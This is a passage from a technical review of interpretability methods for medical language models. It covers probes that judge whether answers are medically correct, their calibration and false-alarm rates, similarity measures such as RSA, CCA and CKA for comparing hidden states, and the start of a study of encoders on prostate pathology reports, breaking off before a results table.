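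Mishra and colleagues then asked four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters a yes-or-no question about each text: whether the answer was medically correct. They trained logistic probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested the probes on the other 100 questions in all four styles. They also applied the probes, without retraining, to 500 questions each from MedMCQA and MMLU-medical, the medical subjects of a general exam benchmark.

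The mean AUROC was 0.775 on new textbook-style questions. It fell by an average of 0.095 in the other three styles, by 0.12 on MMLU-medical and by 0.21 on MedMCQA. Mishra and colleagues also tested transfer between specialties, using the 351 questions with a specialty label. They trained probes on seven of the 15 specialties and tested them on the other eight. Over five random splits, AUROC fell by an average of only 0.031.

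| Model | Textbook | Patient | Clinical note | Casual | MMLU-medical | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.608 | 0.661 | 0.585 | 0.520 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.768 | 0.735 | 0.614 | 0.701 | 0.614 | 0.555 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 | 0.707 | 0.623 | 0.723 | 0.690 | 0.564 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.802 | 0.731 | 0.681 | 0.699 | 0.721 | 0.603 |
| Mean | 0.775 | 0.728 | 0.631 | 0.696 | 0.653 | 0.561 |

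Mishra and colleagues conclude that the truth direction is largely robust to writing style. That seems fair for patient language and perhaps for casual writing, but not for clinical shorthand, where the mean AUROC of 0.631 is lower than on a different exam. Shorthand is also the style closest to what doctors type into hospital records. Training on a mix of all four styles raised the shorthand score by more than 0.12 for Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. A difference-of-means probe also scored an average of 0.07 higher on shorthand than the logistic probe.

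Mishra and colleagues chose layers in a way that makes the style results look better than they are. For each model and style, they reported the layer with the highest AUROC on the test questions themselves. Shuffling the training labels should bring the AUROC to about 0.5, but with this selection the averages for the four styles were between 0.539 and 0.578, and one case reached 0.622. When they instead chose each model's layer using only textbook questions, the mean loss across styles rose from 0.095 to 0.160.

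The exam results used layers fixed on MedQA, so 0.160 is the fairer figure to compare with them. By that measure, changing the style lowers the probe's performance more than switching to MMLU-medical does, and about three quarters as much as switching to MedMCQA.

### Who wrote the answers

MedMCQA questions are much shorter than MedQA's case descriptions, which might explain the large loss. To test this, Mishra and colleagues had Sonnet expand 100 of them into MedQA-style cases without changing the answers. AUROC barely changed, going from 0.561 to 0.559. They concluded that the cause is probably how MedMCQA's questions are constructed, most plausibly how the wrong options were written.

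The training answers are at least as likely a cause. Sonnet had rewritten those too, and it tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones. A classifier using only word count reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten texts, compared with 0.52 on MedMCQA's own options. When Sonnet rewrote the answers as well as the questions for the same 100 MedMCQA items, the MedQA probe's score rose to 0.727.

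Mishra and colleagues also trained and tested a probe on MedQA's original answer options, where word count barely helps to identify wrong answers. Its mean AUROC was 0.653. They rightly take this as evidence that the probe detects more than length, but it also suggests that a good part of the 0.775 came from Sonnet's rewriting. The other probes also scored 0.653 on MMLU-medical, whose options Sonnet had not rewritten either. Against a baseline of 0.653, the loss on MMLU-medical disappears and the loss on MedMCQA shrinks to about 0.09. The comparison is rough because the probes were trained on different texts, but moving to another exam may reduce performance less than it appears to from the headline figures.

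Mishra and colleagues avoided the length problem in a small test of 84 medical questions that members of the public had posted on Reddit and verified physicians had answered. Sonnet extracted a correct claim from each physician's reply and minimally edited it to make a wrong version, for example by swapping one drug for another. Word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.51 on these pairs. Without retraining, the probes' best-layer AUROCs were 0.695 on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.680 on Llama-3-8B, 0.606 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.542 on Gemma-2-2B, where the confidence interval includes chance.

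### The most confident mistakes

Mishra and colleagues also read the Llama-3-8B probe's most confident errors, eight in each style. In 14 of the 32 cases, the probe had scored a plausible wrong answer as correct. One such answer attributed a patient's osteoarthritis to the immune system attacking the cartilage, which would be a reasonable explanation for rheumatoid arthritis. In another 11 cases, the probe was confidently wrong about both answers to the same question. For a question about p-values, it scored the wrong answer 1.000 and the correct one 0.003.

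The remaining seven errors were correct answers that contained a negation. One stated that the drug bromocriptine was "not likely to be the causative agent" of a patient's symptoms, and the probe scored it 0.000. Levinstein and Herrmann described the same failure. Mishra and colleagues attribute it to mostly affirmative training answers and suggest adding negated ones or using the two-dimensional method of Bürger and colleagues, though they have not yet tested either fix on medical questions.

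### Asking the model instead

A probe requires access to hidden states and a supply of labelled questions, so it should beat signals that need neither. Mishra and colleagues compared it with three:

- Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens as it writes a reply. High entropy suggests uncertainty.
- Self-consistency draws three more replies with some randomness and counts how many agree with the model's default reply.
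- The yes-probability comes from asking the model whether the answer is correct and calculating P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) for its first token. Kadavath and colleagues proposed this kind of self-evaluation in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022).

Averaged over the four styles, the probes beat entropy by 0.13 to 0.31 and self-consistency by 0.06 to 0.11. The yes-probability was much stronger than either. The probes beat it by 0.05 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.04 on Gemma-3-4B and less than 0.01 on Qwen2.5-7B, and tied with it at 0.770 on Llama-3-8B.

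Even the tie probably overstates the probe's performance. Its scores in this comparison match those from an evaluation that used all 500 questions in every style except textbook, and the probe had already trained on the textbook versions of 400 of them. On the 100 new questions alone, the probe's four-style average for Llama-3-8B is 0.728. The yes-probability involves no training, so the overlap could not have raised its score.

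Mishra and colleagues say the probe's remaining advantage is speed, because it needs only one run of the model and no generated text. But the same run also gives the yes-probability, and some commercial interfaces provide it. These results give little reason to prefer the probe for a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Two studies outside medicine found similarly small gains over simple signals. In one, *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe predicted whether a language model would be sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics questions. Its AUROC was 0.033 higher than that of a classifier fitted to the model's entropy, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141.

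*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) adds question difficulty to the signals a probe should beat. Early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions of which questions it would get wrong once the baseline included answer length, token confidence and difficulty. They could still separate a correct from an incorrect answer to the same question. The medical test controls for difficulty by pairing every question with one correct and one wrong answer, so a probe gains nothing by recognising hard questions.

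If a provider reveals no probabilities, users can only ask the model to state its confidence. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (2026) compared such statements on medical questions. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but ranked fifth in how well its confidence matched its results, because it was overconfident.

### Turning scores into probabilities

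AUROC measures only ranking. If a doctor sees a score of 0.9 next to an answer, they will probably assume that about nine in ten such answers are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far this is from the truth. The researcher sorts answers into bins by score, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of answers that are correct:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in bin b − average score in bin b|

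where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose that 40 of 100 answers have an average score of 0.95 but only 75% of them are correct, while the other 60 have an average score of 0.55 and 55% are correct. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.08. Researchers usually consider a value below 0.05 good.

The medical probes had a mean ECE of 0.341. A likely reason is overfitting: with only 800 training texts and at least 2,304 weights, each probe learned to give scores near 0 or 1. Platt scaling corrects such scores with a logistic curve:

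p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + c)))

Here s is the raw score, and the researcher fits a and c on separate labelled answers. If a is positive, the order of the answers stays the same, so AUROC does not change. Platt scaling reduced the mean ECE to 0.135, and only one of the 16 combinations of model and style got below 0.05. Some of the remaining error may be noise. Each final test had only about 100 texts for ten bins, so even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE clearly above zero.

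The scores also shifted with the style of the text. For Llama-3-8B, the cut-off that best separated correct from wrong answers was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patient language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for casual writing. A hospital that set the cut-off on textbook questions would flag a very different number of answers once doctors typed in shorthand.

Calibration can also fail on new data in systems that do not use probes. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to its triage systems on development data and kept it fixed. The probabilities were visibly miscalibrated on real messages from patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

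A probe can be very well calibrated when the test questions resemble its training questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.015 for a probe on Qwen3-14B, against 0.178 for the model's stated confidence, on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. The probe was trained on questions from the same benchmark. When used to choose the best of several sampled answers, it only about matched a majority vote.

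*Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs* (Berkowitz, Kivelson and colleagues, 2025) presents PING, a framework that makes calibration part of the training instead of correcting it afterwards. Berkowitz and colleagues report that PING matched or exceeded the accuracy of the models' generated answers on benchmarks that included MedMCQA, and cut expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 96%. On a model whose safety training made it withhold all medical answers, PING recovered 87% of the lost MedMCQA performance.

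Unlike the probes above, PING replaces the model's answer instead of judging it. In the worked example for *Pingkit*, the accompanying software from Tatonetti Lab, a small neural network trains on 5,000 exam questions to predict which of the letters A to D is correct. As with MedProb, some of PING's accuracy may come from the labelled questions rather than from the model. Its calibration results are still encouraging, but they don't show how well the same training would work for a probe that flags errors.

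### How many flags would be right?

Even a well-calibrated probe can produce mostly false alarms when wrong answers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a probe flags 73% of wrong answers (its sensitivity) and passes 73% of correct ones (its specificity). Both values are close to the mean accuracy of 0.733 that the medical probes reached on textbook-style questions, using the cut-off that worked best on the test set.

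If a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong, the probe catches about 0.73 × 50 ≈ 37 of them and misses 13. It also flags about 0.27 × 950 ≈ 257 correct answers. A doctor would have to review 294 flagged answers, of which only about one in eight would be wrong. In the medical test sets, half the answers were wrong, so about 73% of the same probe's flags would be correct. Platt scaling fitted to such a set would also make the probe greatly overestimate the probability of error when 95% of the answers are correct.

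The probe becomes less useful as the model improves. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026), an automated judge found false or unsupported content in 42% of answers to clinical guideline questions. When the models could look up the guidelines, the figure fell to 4%. With the assumed sensitivity and specificity, about 66% of the probe's flags would be correct at the 42% error rate, and about 10% at the 4% rate.

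Flags can still help reviewers decide which answers to check first. In the example with 50 wrong answers, 12% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 2% of the others. This is useful if someone has time to check 294 answers but not 1,000. The lower error rate would not justify leaving the other 706 unchecked where one wrong dose can kill.

### From exam options to written answers

The main results above all come from exam options, but doctors and patients usually want a written answer. The wrong options in the medical test came from exam writers, and Mishra and colleagues picked one at random for each question, so the model might never have chosen it. A hospital needs to catch the errors that the model produces because it rates them above the correct answer. These may well be harder for a probe to detect in the same model's hidden states, though exam results cannot be used to measure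 how much harder.

Written answers can also be partly right. A paragraph about treating an overdose might name the correct drug but the wrong dose, or give advice that is sound for most patients but dangerous for someone with kidney failure. A doctor given a single score for the whole paragraph would not know which statement to check.

Labels for such answers are also hard to get. In *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* (2026), raters often disagreed about which answers contained hallucinations. The guideline benchmark used an automated judge calibrated against human raters who could tell which answers came from models with document lookup. A probe trained on labels like these would learn the raters' inconsistencies or the judge's biases along with any signal of correctness.

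Mishra and colleagues say their follow-up work will focus mainly on free-form clinical answers. They also cite *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, in which Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers worked on short questions, but probes trained on short questions did not work on long answers. If this holds in medicine, a probe for free-form clinical answers will need training data in which doctors have marked each wrong statement.

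## Comparing hidden states across models with similarity measures

Similarity measures compare the hidden states that two models, or one model at two stages of training, produce for the same texts. Unlike probes, they don't require labels for a property chosen in advance. Researchers use them to find out how much fine-tuning changed a model, whether medical pre-training affects its hidden states, and in which layers two models differ most.

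Similarity measures compare how two models arrange the same texts in their hidden states. Comparing the hidden states number by number would not work for separately trained models, because the 17th number in BioBERT's hidden state has no particular relation to the 17th in Llama's, and the two hidden states may not have the same length.

### RSA, canonical correlation and CKA

The researcher runs n texts through both models and takes one hidden state per text from each model. Each model's hidden states become the rows of a table, X with p columns for the first model and Y with q columns for the second. The researcher then subtracts each column's mean.

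Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare brains with computer models. *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations* (2019) applies it to language encoders. With d as the distance between two texts, the score is:

RSA = correlation of d(xᵢ, xⱼ) with d(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs i < j

For 400 notes, each model has 79,800 pairwise distances. The researcher has to choose a distance measure (often Euclidean or cosine) and a correlation coefficient (Pearson, or Spearman, which uses only ranks).

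Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each model such that the texts' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. This gives correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, and the simplest score is their average. Two variants try to reduce the influence of noisy directions:

- Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first reduces each table to its largest principal components, the directions along which the texts vary most. It keeps enough of them to explain a set share of the variance, often 99%.
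- Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) takes a weighted average, Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ. The weight αᵢ is larger when the i-th canonical direction overlaps more with the columns of X.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from dot products between texts instead of distances. In its linear form, the whole calculation reduces to

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared overlap between every column of X and every column of Y, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA for comparing neural networks and set out which changes to the hidden states leave each measure the same. The first row below adds RSA.

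| Measure | Same after a rotation? | Same after overall rescaling? | Same after any invertible linear map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distance, Pearson) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same subspace |
| PWCCA | No, because the weights depend on the coordinates | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |

An invertible linear map can rotate, stretch and skew the hidden states, as long as it does not collapse any direction. A good argument for ignoring such maps is that the next layer's weights can undo them exactly, so the model's output need not change. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to scale, and that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components. They argue that a measure that ignores stretching therefore discards information that is consistent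 across networks and useful for tasks.

### Four reports and a stretch

An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose each of a model's hidden states consists of two numbers, and four pathology reports lie at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first number might encode whether the report mentions cancer, and the second whether it mentions inflammation. Fine-tuning then multiplies the first number by ten, moving the reports to (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 1) and (10, 1).

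For RSA, the six distances between reports, in a fixed order, are:

- before: 1, 1, 1.41, 1.41, 1, 1
- after: 10, 1, 10.05, 10.05, 1, 10

Their Pearson correlation is about 0.50. With Spearman's rank correlation, it is 0.87.

For linear CKA, subtracting the means leaves columns of ±0.5 before fine-tuning, and columns of ±5 and ±0.5 afterwards. XᵀX then has 1 and 1 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 100 and 1, and YᵀX has 10 and 1, with zeros elsewhere. So

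CKA = (10² + 1²) / (√(1² + 1²) × √(100² + 1²)) = 101 / 141.4 ≈ 0.71

Each new coordinate is a multiple of an old one, so both canonical correlations are exactly 1 and the CCA score is 1.00. A linear probe for cancer or inflammation also remains perfect once the cut-off for cancer moves from 0.5 to 5.

A researcher using RSA with Pearson correlation could report that fine-tuning substantially reorganised the model, while one using CCA could report that it changed nothing, and both calculations would be correct. A similarity score therefore means little unless the paper names the measure, the distance and the type of correlation.

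Suppose further training deletes the second coordinate, so that the reports lie at (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 0) and (10, 0). A probe for inflammation now performs at chance. Yet linear CKA between the stretched model and the new one is 0.99995, because almost all the variance was on the first axis. SVCCA could also miss the loss. The first axis accounts for 100/101, or 99.01%, of the stretched model's variance, so a 99% threshold would discard the inflammation axis before the comparison.

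When the two models are versions of the same model, their coordinates correspond, so a researcher can also measure directly how far each hidden state moved. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) does this alongside CKA, dividing the length of each hidden state's change by the state's original length. In the example, this ratio is 9 for the report at (1, 0) and 0 for the one at (0, 1), which shows that only the first report moved.

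### Which texts, and which hidden states

A similarity score also depends on the texts used to compute it. *PRISM* (2026) ran Wikipedia passages, web text and maths questions through models at successive stages of training. The size of the change from one intermediate stage, and the layers where it occurred, varied with both the model and the input text. Two encoders might therefore look similar on Wikipedia but differ on discharge summaries, and a hospital would care only about the second result.

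The choice of texts can also make unrelated models look alike. If every cancer report in the sample comes from one hospital and every benign report from another, a model that groups reports by diagnosis and a model that groups them by template will have similar tables of distances. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, by Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, links RSA to contradictory findings, particularly in comparisons between primate vision and neural networks. Confounded stimuli can cause such contradictions, because the similarity may disappear on another set of images or reports that lacks the confound. The evidence-strength corpus would be a poor choice of texts because a claim's grade nearly coincided with its source.

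A careful researcher would include cancer and benign reports from both hospitals. If that is impossible, the researcher can partly correct for the problem by measuring the surface similarity of the texts, for example by word overlap, and using regression to remove the part of each model's distances that this similarity explains. The remaining distances then give a fairer comparison.

Models with different vocabularies, such as BERT and PubMedBERT, split text into tokens that do not match one to one, so most comparisons across models use one vector per text. PRISM averages the token vectors, while *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) uses the vector of the last input token. Averaging gives weight to every token in a long note, including template text.

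### Too few texts and too many dimensions

Clinical datasets are often small, and hidden states are wide. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map cannot distinguish between models whose hidden states have at least as many independent dimensions as there are texts. With 500 notes and two decoders of width 4,096, all the canonical correlations will normally equal 1, whatever the models have learned. SVCCA can avoid this by keeping few components, but the result then depends on the threshold the researcher sets.

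CKA can still be computed with few texts, but the usual estimate is then too high. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that it approaches 1, even for random, unrelated tables, as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of texts. For two tables of independent random numbers, each with n texts and p dimensions, the expected value is roughly p / (p + n). With 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.89 for 500 notes and 0.29 for 10,000. Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the bias is usually smaller, but it could still account for a good part of a CKA of 0.9 on a few hundred notes.

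The bias comes from the diagonal of each table of dot products, where each text is compared with itself. Every text resembles itself in every model, so these entries agree even when the others don't. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses an estimator that sets the diagonals to zero. Debiased CKA applies this correction and ranges from −1 to 1, with unrelated tables scoring around 0. Its estimates are still noisy when the sample is small. In tests on image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA became stable at 10,000 images, but one version sensitive to close neighbours needed 30,000. These counts may not carry over to text, but few medical comparisons use nearly that many samples.

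A related problem in RSA is that the 79,800 distances between 400 notes are not independent, because each note contributes to 399 of them. A standard test that assumes independence will give a p-value that is far too small. The researcher should instead shuffle the notes in one model many times, recompute the correlation after each shuffle, and count how often it is at least as high as the original.

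### Outliers and dominant dimensions

One unusual text can determine the result. Suppose each model represents each report as a single number, and four reports have the values 0, 1, 0, 1 in one model and 0, 0, 1, 1 in the other. Linear CKA is 0. Adding a fifth report with the value 10 in both models raises it to 0.97, although the values for the first four reports have not changed. In a clinical dataset, the fifth report could be an empty template or a note consisting only of laboratory values.

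A few very large coordinates can have the same effect across all texts. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) limits their influence by clipping values at the 95th percentile of absolute size, then scaling every vector to the same length before computing debiased CKA. This is sensible, but it changes what the score measures, since some models may rely on the large coordinates.

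Even without outliers, the property that accounts for most of the variance may not be the most important one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compares many pairs of small networks, each trained to compute two features. Euclidean RSA depends heavily on whichever feature has the larger variance, even though networks that compute the same two features should be the most similar. The paper warns that the results can mislead when one feature dominates. In a clinical model, note length or document type could be the dominant feature and hide differences in how two models encode disease.

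### Testing the measures

Kornblith and colleagues proposed testing similarity measures on networks that have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting points. A good measure should rate layer 5 of one network as most similar to layer 5 of another. They trained ten image classifiers with ten layers each, and linear CKA found the matching layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the better version of SVCCA and 11.1% for PWCCA. These results helped make CKA popular, but the advantage was specific to those networks. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on transformers, the architecture behind clinical language models, all the measures did reasonably well and one form of CCA was among the best.

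In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) set a harder test, checking whether a measure responds to changes that affect what a model can do but not to other changes. They deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the original exceeded the normal distance between two BERTs with different random seeds. The CKA distance passed that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a probe for the sentiment of film reviews had dropped from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. The problem shown by the lost inflammation axis therefore also occurs at a realistic scale.

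PWCCA detected deletions much sooner, when about 55% of the components had been removed, but it was too sensitive to random seeds. It rated layer 7 of one BERT as further from layer 7 of a BERT trained with a different seed than from any other layer of the first BERT.

Ding and colleagues also tested an older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance. It rotates one table to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. After scaling both tables so that their squared entries sum to 1, the distance is

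d = 2 − 2 × (sum of the singular values of YᵀX)

where 0 means identical up to rotation and 2 is the maximum. For the four reports before and after the stretch, d is 0.45. The singular values enter this formula without squaring, so small directions count for more than they do in CKA.

The table below gives Spearman correlations between each measure's distances and actual differences in behaviour. A good measure would have high values throughout.

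| What differs between the BERT models | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training seed and layer | Probe for question-answer matching | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Pre-training seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pre-training seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
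| Both seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Both seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes is at or near the top in the first four rows, which makes it a good default. No measure does well in the last two. The hidden states in those two rows all came from ordinary sentences, and their similarity barely predicted which models would handle antonyms or numbers in the same way. Clinical notes are full of negations and doses, so two encoders with similar hidden states on routine notes could still differ in how often they misread a dose.

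CKA can also change when behaviour doesn't. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) showed that CKA is sensitive to shifting the hidden states of a subset of texts together. If fine-tuning shifted the hidden states of all dialysis notes equally in one direction, CKA could fall sharply even though a linear classifier separated the same groups as before. They found that in many cases they could easily manipulate the CKA value without substantially changing what the model does, so a low CKA is not proof of a functional difference either.

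*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, tests them against two kinds of ground truth. The first test checks whether a measure rates hidden states as less similar when the models' predictions differ more. The second checks whether it can tell apart groups of models built to be alike within a group and different between groups. Both tests are useful because a measure may identify which models had similar training and still be poor at predicting whether they give the same answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared 14 language models on 800 problems and found such a gap, reporting that models can agree in their hidden states and still disagree in their reasoning.

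### What fine-tuning changes

Studies using different methods have mostly found that fine-tuning changes later layers more than earlier ones. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared clusters of hidden states instead of using RSA or CKA. They grouped the hidden states of words into 600 clusters per layer, before and after fine-tuning, and counted a cluster as preserved if at least 95% of its words matched. In BERT, the overlap was high in the lower layers and had disappeared by the top. In ALBERT, an encoder whose layers share one set of weights, only the first two or three layers overlapped with the original.

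Their clusters also show what changed, which a similarity score cannot. Fewer than 5% of the clusters in BERT's final layers matched parts of speech after they fine-tuned it on sentiment, compared with over 80% after they fine-tuned it to tag parts of speech. The top layers apparently reorganised around the task the model was learning. A clinical encoder fine-tuned to predict mortality may likewise lose information from its top layers that a probe would find in the pre-trained version.

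*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) measured CKA between four language models and their fine-tuned versions. The largest changes were again in the later layers, for every model and task. As its title suggests, the paper separates the size of a change from its importance for the output. The new behaviour may not depend on the layer that changed most, and finding the layer it does depend on requires an intervention.

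A large change in hidden states also does not indicate better training. In *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026), versions of Llama-3-8B whose final layer had moved further from the original tended to predict unseen text slightly worse (a correlation of 0.35). In PRISM, by contrast, CKA stayed above 0.998 in three models after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Because CKA responds little to small components, this does not establish that the models' knowledge stayed the same.

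These similarity scores need a baseline, because training runs that differ only in random seed still produce different models. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) has a good baseline for measuring how a change of training objective affected French biomedical encoders. It compares two models trained with the same objective and data order but different random seeds. Only differences larger than the gap between these two count as an effect of the objective.

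### Clinical sentence pairs

The most detailed medical study is *Predicting Semantic Similarity Between Clinical Sentence Pairs Using Transformer Models* (Ormerod, Martínez del Rincón and Devereux, 2021). Ormerod and colleagues fine-tuned five models to score how similar two clinical sentences are in meaning, from 0 to 5, and compared the predictions with scores from two medical experts. The experts had scored 1,642 pairs for training and 412 for testing.

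The general models, BERT-Large and XLNet-Large, reached correlations of 0.817 and 0.837. The medical models did better, with 0.855 for BioBERT, 0.854 for ClinicalBERT, and 0.867 for a version of BERT trained on discharge summaries. Size does not explain the advantage, since the medical models had 12 layers and the general ones had 24. But Ormerod and colleagues report one result per model, and with 412 pairs the differences among the three medical models could easily be noise.

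For RSA, they compared each model with expert scores rather than with another model. Each item was a sentence pair, and the distance between two items was the difference in their expert scores, so a pair scored 4.5 and a pair scored 1 were 3.5 apart. They correlated the resulting 412 × 412 distance table with tables computed from each layer's hidden states. They also trained linear probes on the same hidden states to predict the expert scores.

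Both methods showed that BERT-Large's classification token carried much less information about similarity around layers 12 to 16 than in earlier or later layers. A further analysis suggested that the information had moved, because after layer 8 the average over all tokens matched the experts' table best. If the researchers had examined only the classification token, they might have concluded that the middle layers encoded little about meaning. The medical models improved more steadily from layer to layer.

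A probe with few training examples may fail even where the information is present. This is unlikely to explain the dip, because basic RSA requires no training and its results agreed with the probe's. The two methods agreed less well on the difference between the two sentences' average hidden states, which predicted similarity well in a probe but matched the experts' table only weakly. The four reports show why this can happen. A probe can pick out one useful direction, while RSA weighs all directions by their variance.

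The best model differed by method. The discharge-summary model made the best predictions, all ten of the best probes used XLNet, and BioBERT gave the best match in RSA. That match had a correlation of 0.54 and combined several tables of distances. Most of the weight was on the final layer's classification token, and some was on a simple measure of word overlap. The best XLNet probe reached 0.90, well above the model's own 0.837. Part of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers trained and tested the probes by cross-validation within the 412 test pairs, and 0.90 is the best of some 420 combinations of model, layer and type of vector.

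The study's error analysis shows that none of these scores measures clinical understanding. The models often rated two prescriptions as similar when they had the same format but different drugs, such as ibuprofen for pain and gabapentin at bedtime. In 77 of the 100 worst errors, the models overestimated similarity, and many of these errors involved sentences that shared words or a template.

### Medical and general decoders

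An analysis of five encoders on prostate pathology reports also used RSA, but few studies seem to compare medical decoders directly with their general counterparts. Recent medical papers have mostly applied CKA within one model. *Dense Clinical Contrasts* uses 1,992 samples to compare a 36-layer model before and after its medical knowledge is updated. *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (2025) compares a model's hidden states under prompts that assign it different medical roles. Neither comparison can show whether medical pre-training matters.

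Gemma 3 and MedGemma would be a natural pair for such a study, and a hospital could run both on its own notes. However, developers usually release one version of each model, so outsiders have no baseline for how much two training runs would differ by chance. A low similarity also would not show that medical text was responsible, because further training on any text changes a model. To isolate the effect of medical text, a researcher could train Gemma 3 further on a similar amount of non-medical text as a control, then check whether MedGemma's hidden states on clinical notes differ more from Gemma 3's than the control's do.

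## A combined analysis of five encoders on prostate pathology reports

Hsu and colleagues wanted to know how much medical pre-training helps when a hospital fine-tunes an encoder on a few thousand of its own notes. They introduced their framework, SUFO, in 2023 and revised it in 2024. It is named for the four methods it combines: supervised probing, unsupervised similarity analysis (RSA), feature dynamics (plots of how the classes separate during fine-tuning) and outlier analysis. They applied all four to the same hospital reports, so their study shows how well the methods work together in practice.

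The analysis compared five encoders with about 110 million parameters each. BERT and TNLR, a Microsoft encoder, were pre-trained on general text. BioBERT and Clinical BioBERT were pre-trained on general text and then on medical text, while PubMedBERT was pre-trained on medical text alone. TNLR has a different training objective and attention mechanism from the other four, so its pre-training text may not explain how it differs from them.

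These models are small by current standards. *Enhancing Trustworthy Clinical Diagnosis Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2025) covers decoders with 7 and 70 billion parameters. Researchers also increasingly edit a model's internals instead of only observing them. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which inhibiting an internal feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, changed which symptom the model suggested asking about. SUFO is mostly observational, so it provides little evidence about which information the encoders use.

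### Reports that state the answer

The data are 2,907 pathology reports on patients whose prostates surgeons at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) removed between 2001 and 2018. The reports average 471 tokens, so most fit within the encoders' limit of 512. Each report has four labels:

- The primary Gleason grade describes how aggressive the most common growth pattern in the tumour looks. Grades 3, 4 and 5 make up 67%, 30% and 3% of the reports.
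- The secondary Gleason grade does the same for the next most common pattern, with a split of 39%, 53% and 8%.
- Margin status records whether the tumour reaches the cut surface of the removed tissue, which it does in 26% of reports.
- Seminal vesicle invasion records whether the tumour has spread into the glands behind the prostate, as in 13% of reports.

On a doctor's advice, Hsu and colleagues dropped reports with a Gleason grade of 2 or no grade, about 1.4% of the total. They used 71% of the data for training, 18% for validation and 11% for testing.

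The answer often appears in the text. One of the anonymised samples gives the Gleason score twice as "4 + 3 = 7", where the first number is the primary grade, so the model only has to find a digit, which is much easier than grading a tumour. Word counts would work poorly, because "3 + 4 = 7" contains the same tokens in a different order, but a short search pattern might do well. Hsu and colleagues report no such baseline, so it is unclear how much the task needs a language model.

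### Probing rank and fine-tuned rank

Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned each model for up to 25 epochs (passes through the training data). Their probe was a single output layer on the classification token, and they also probed a randomly initialised BERT. The scores below are macro-F1 on the test set, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets for the primary Gleason task.

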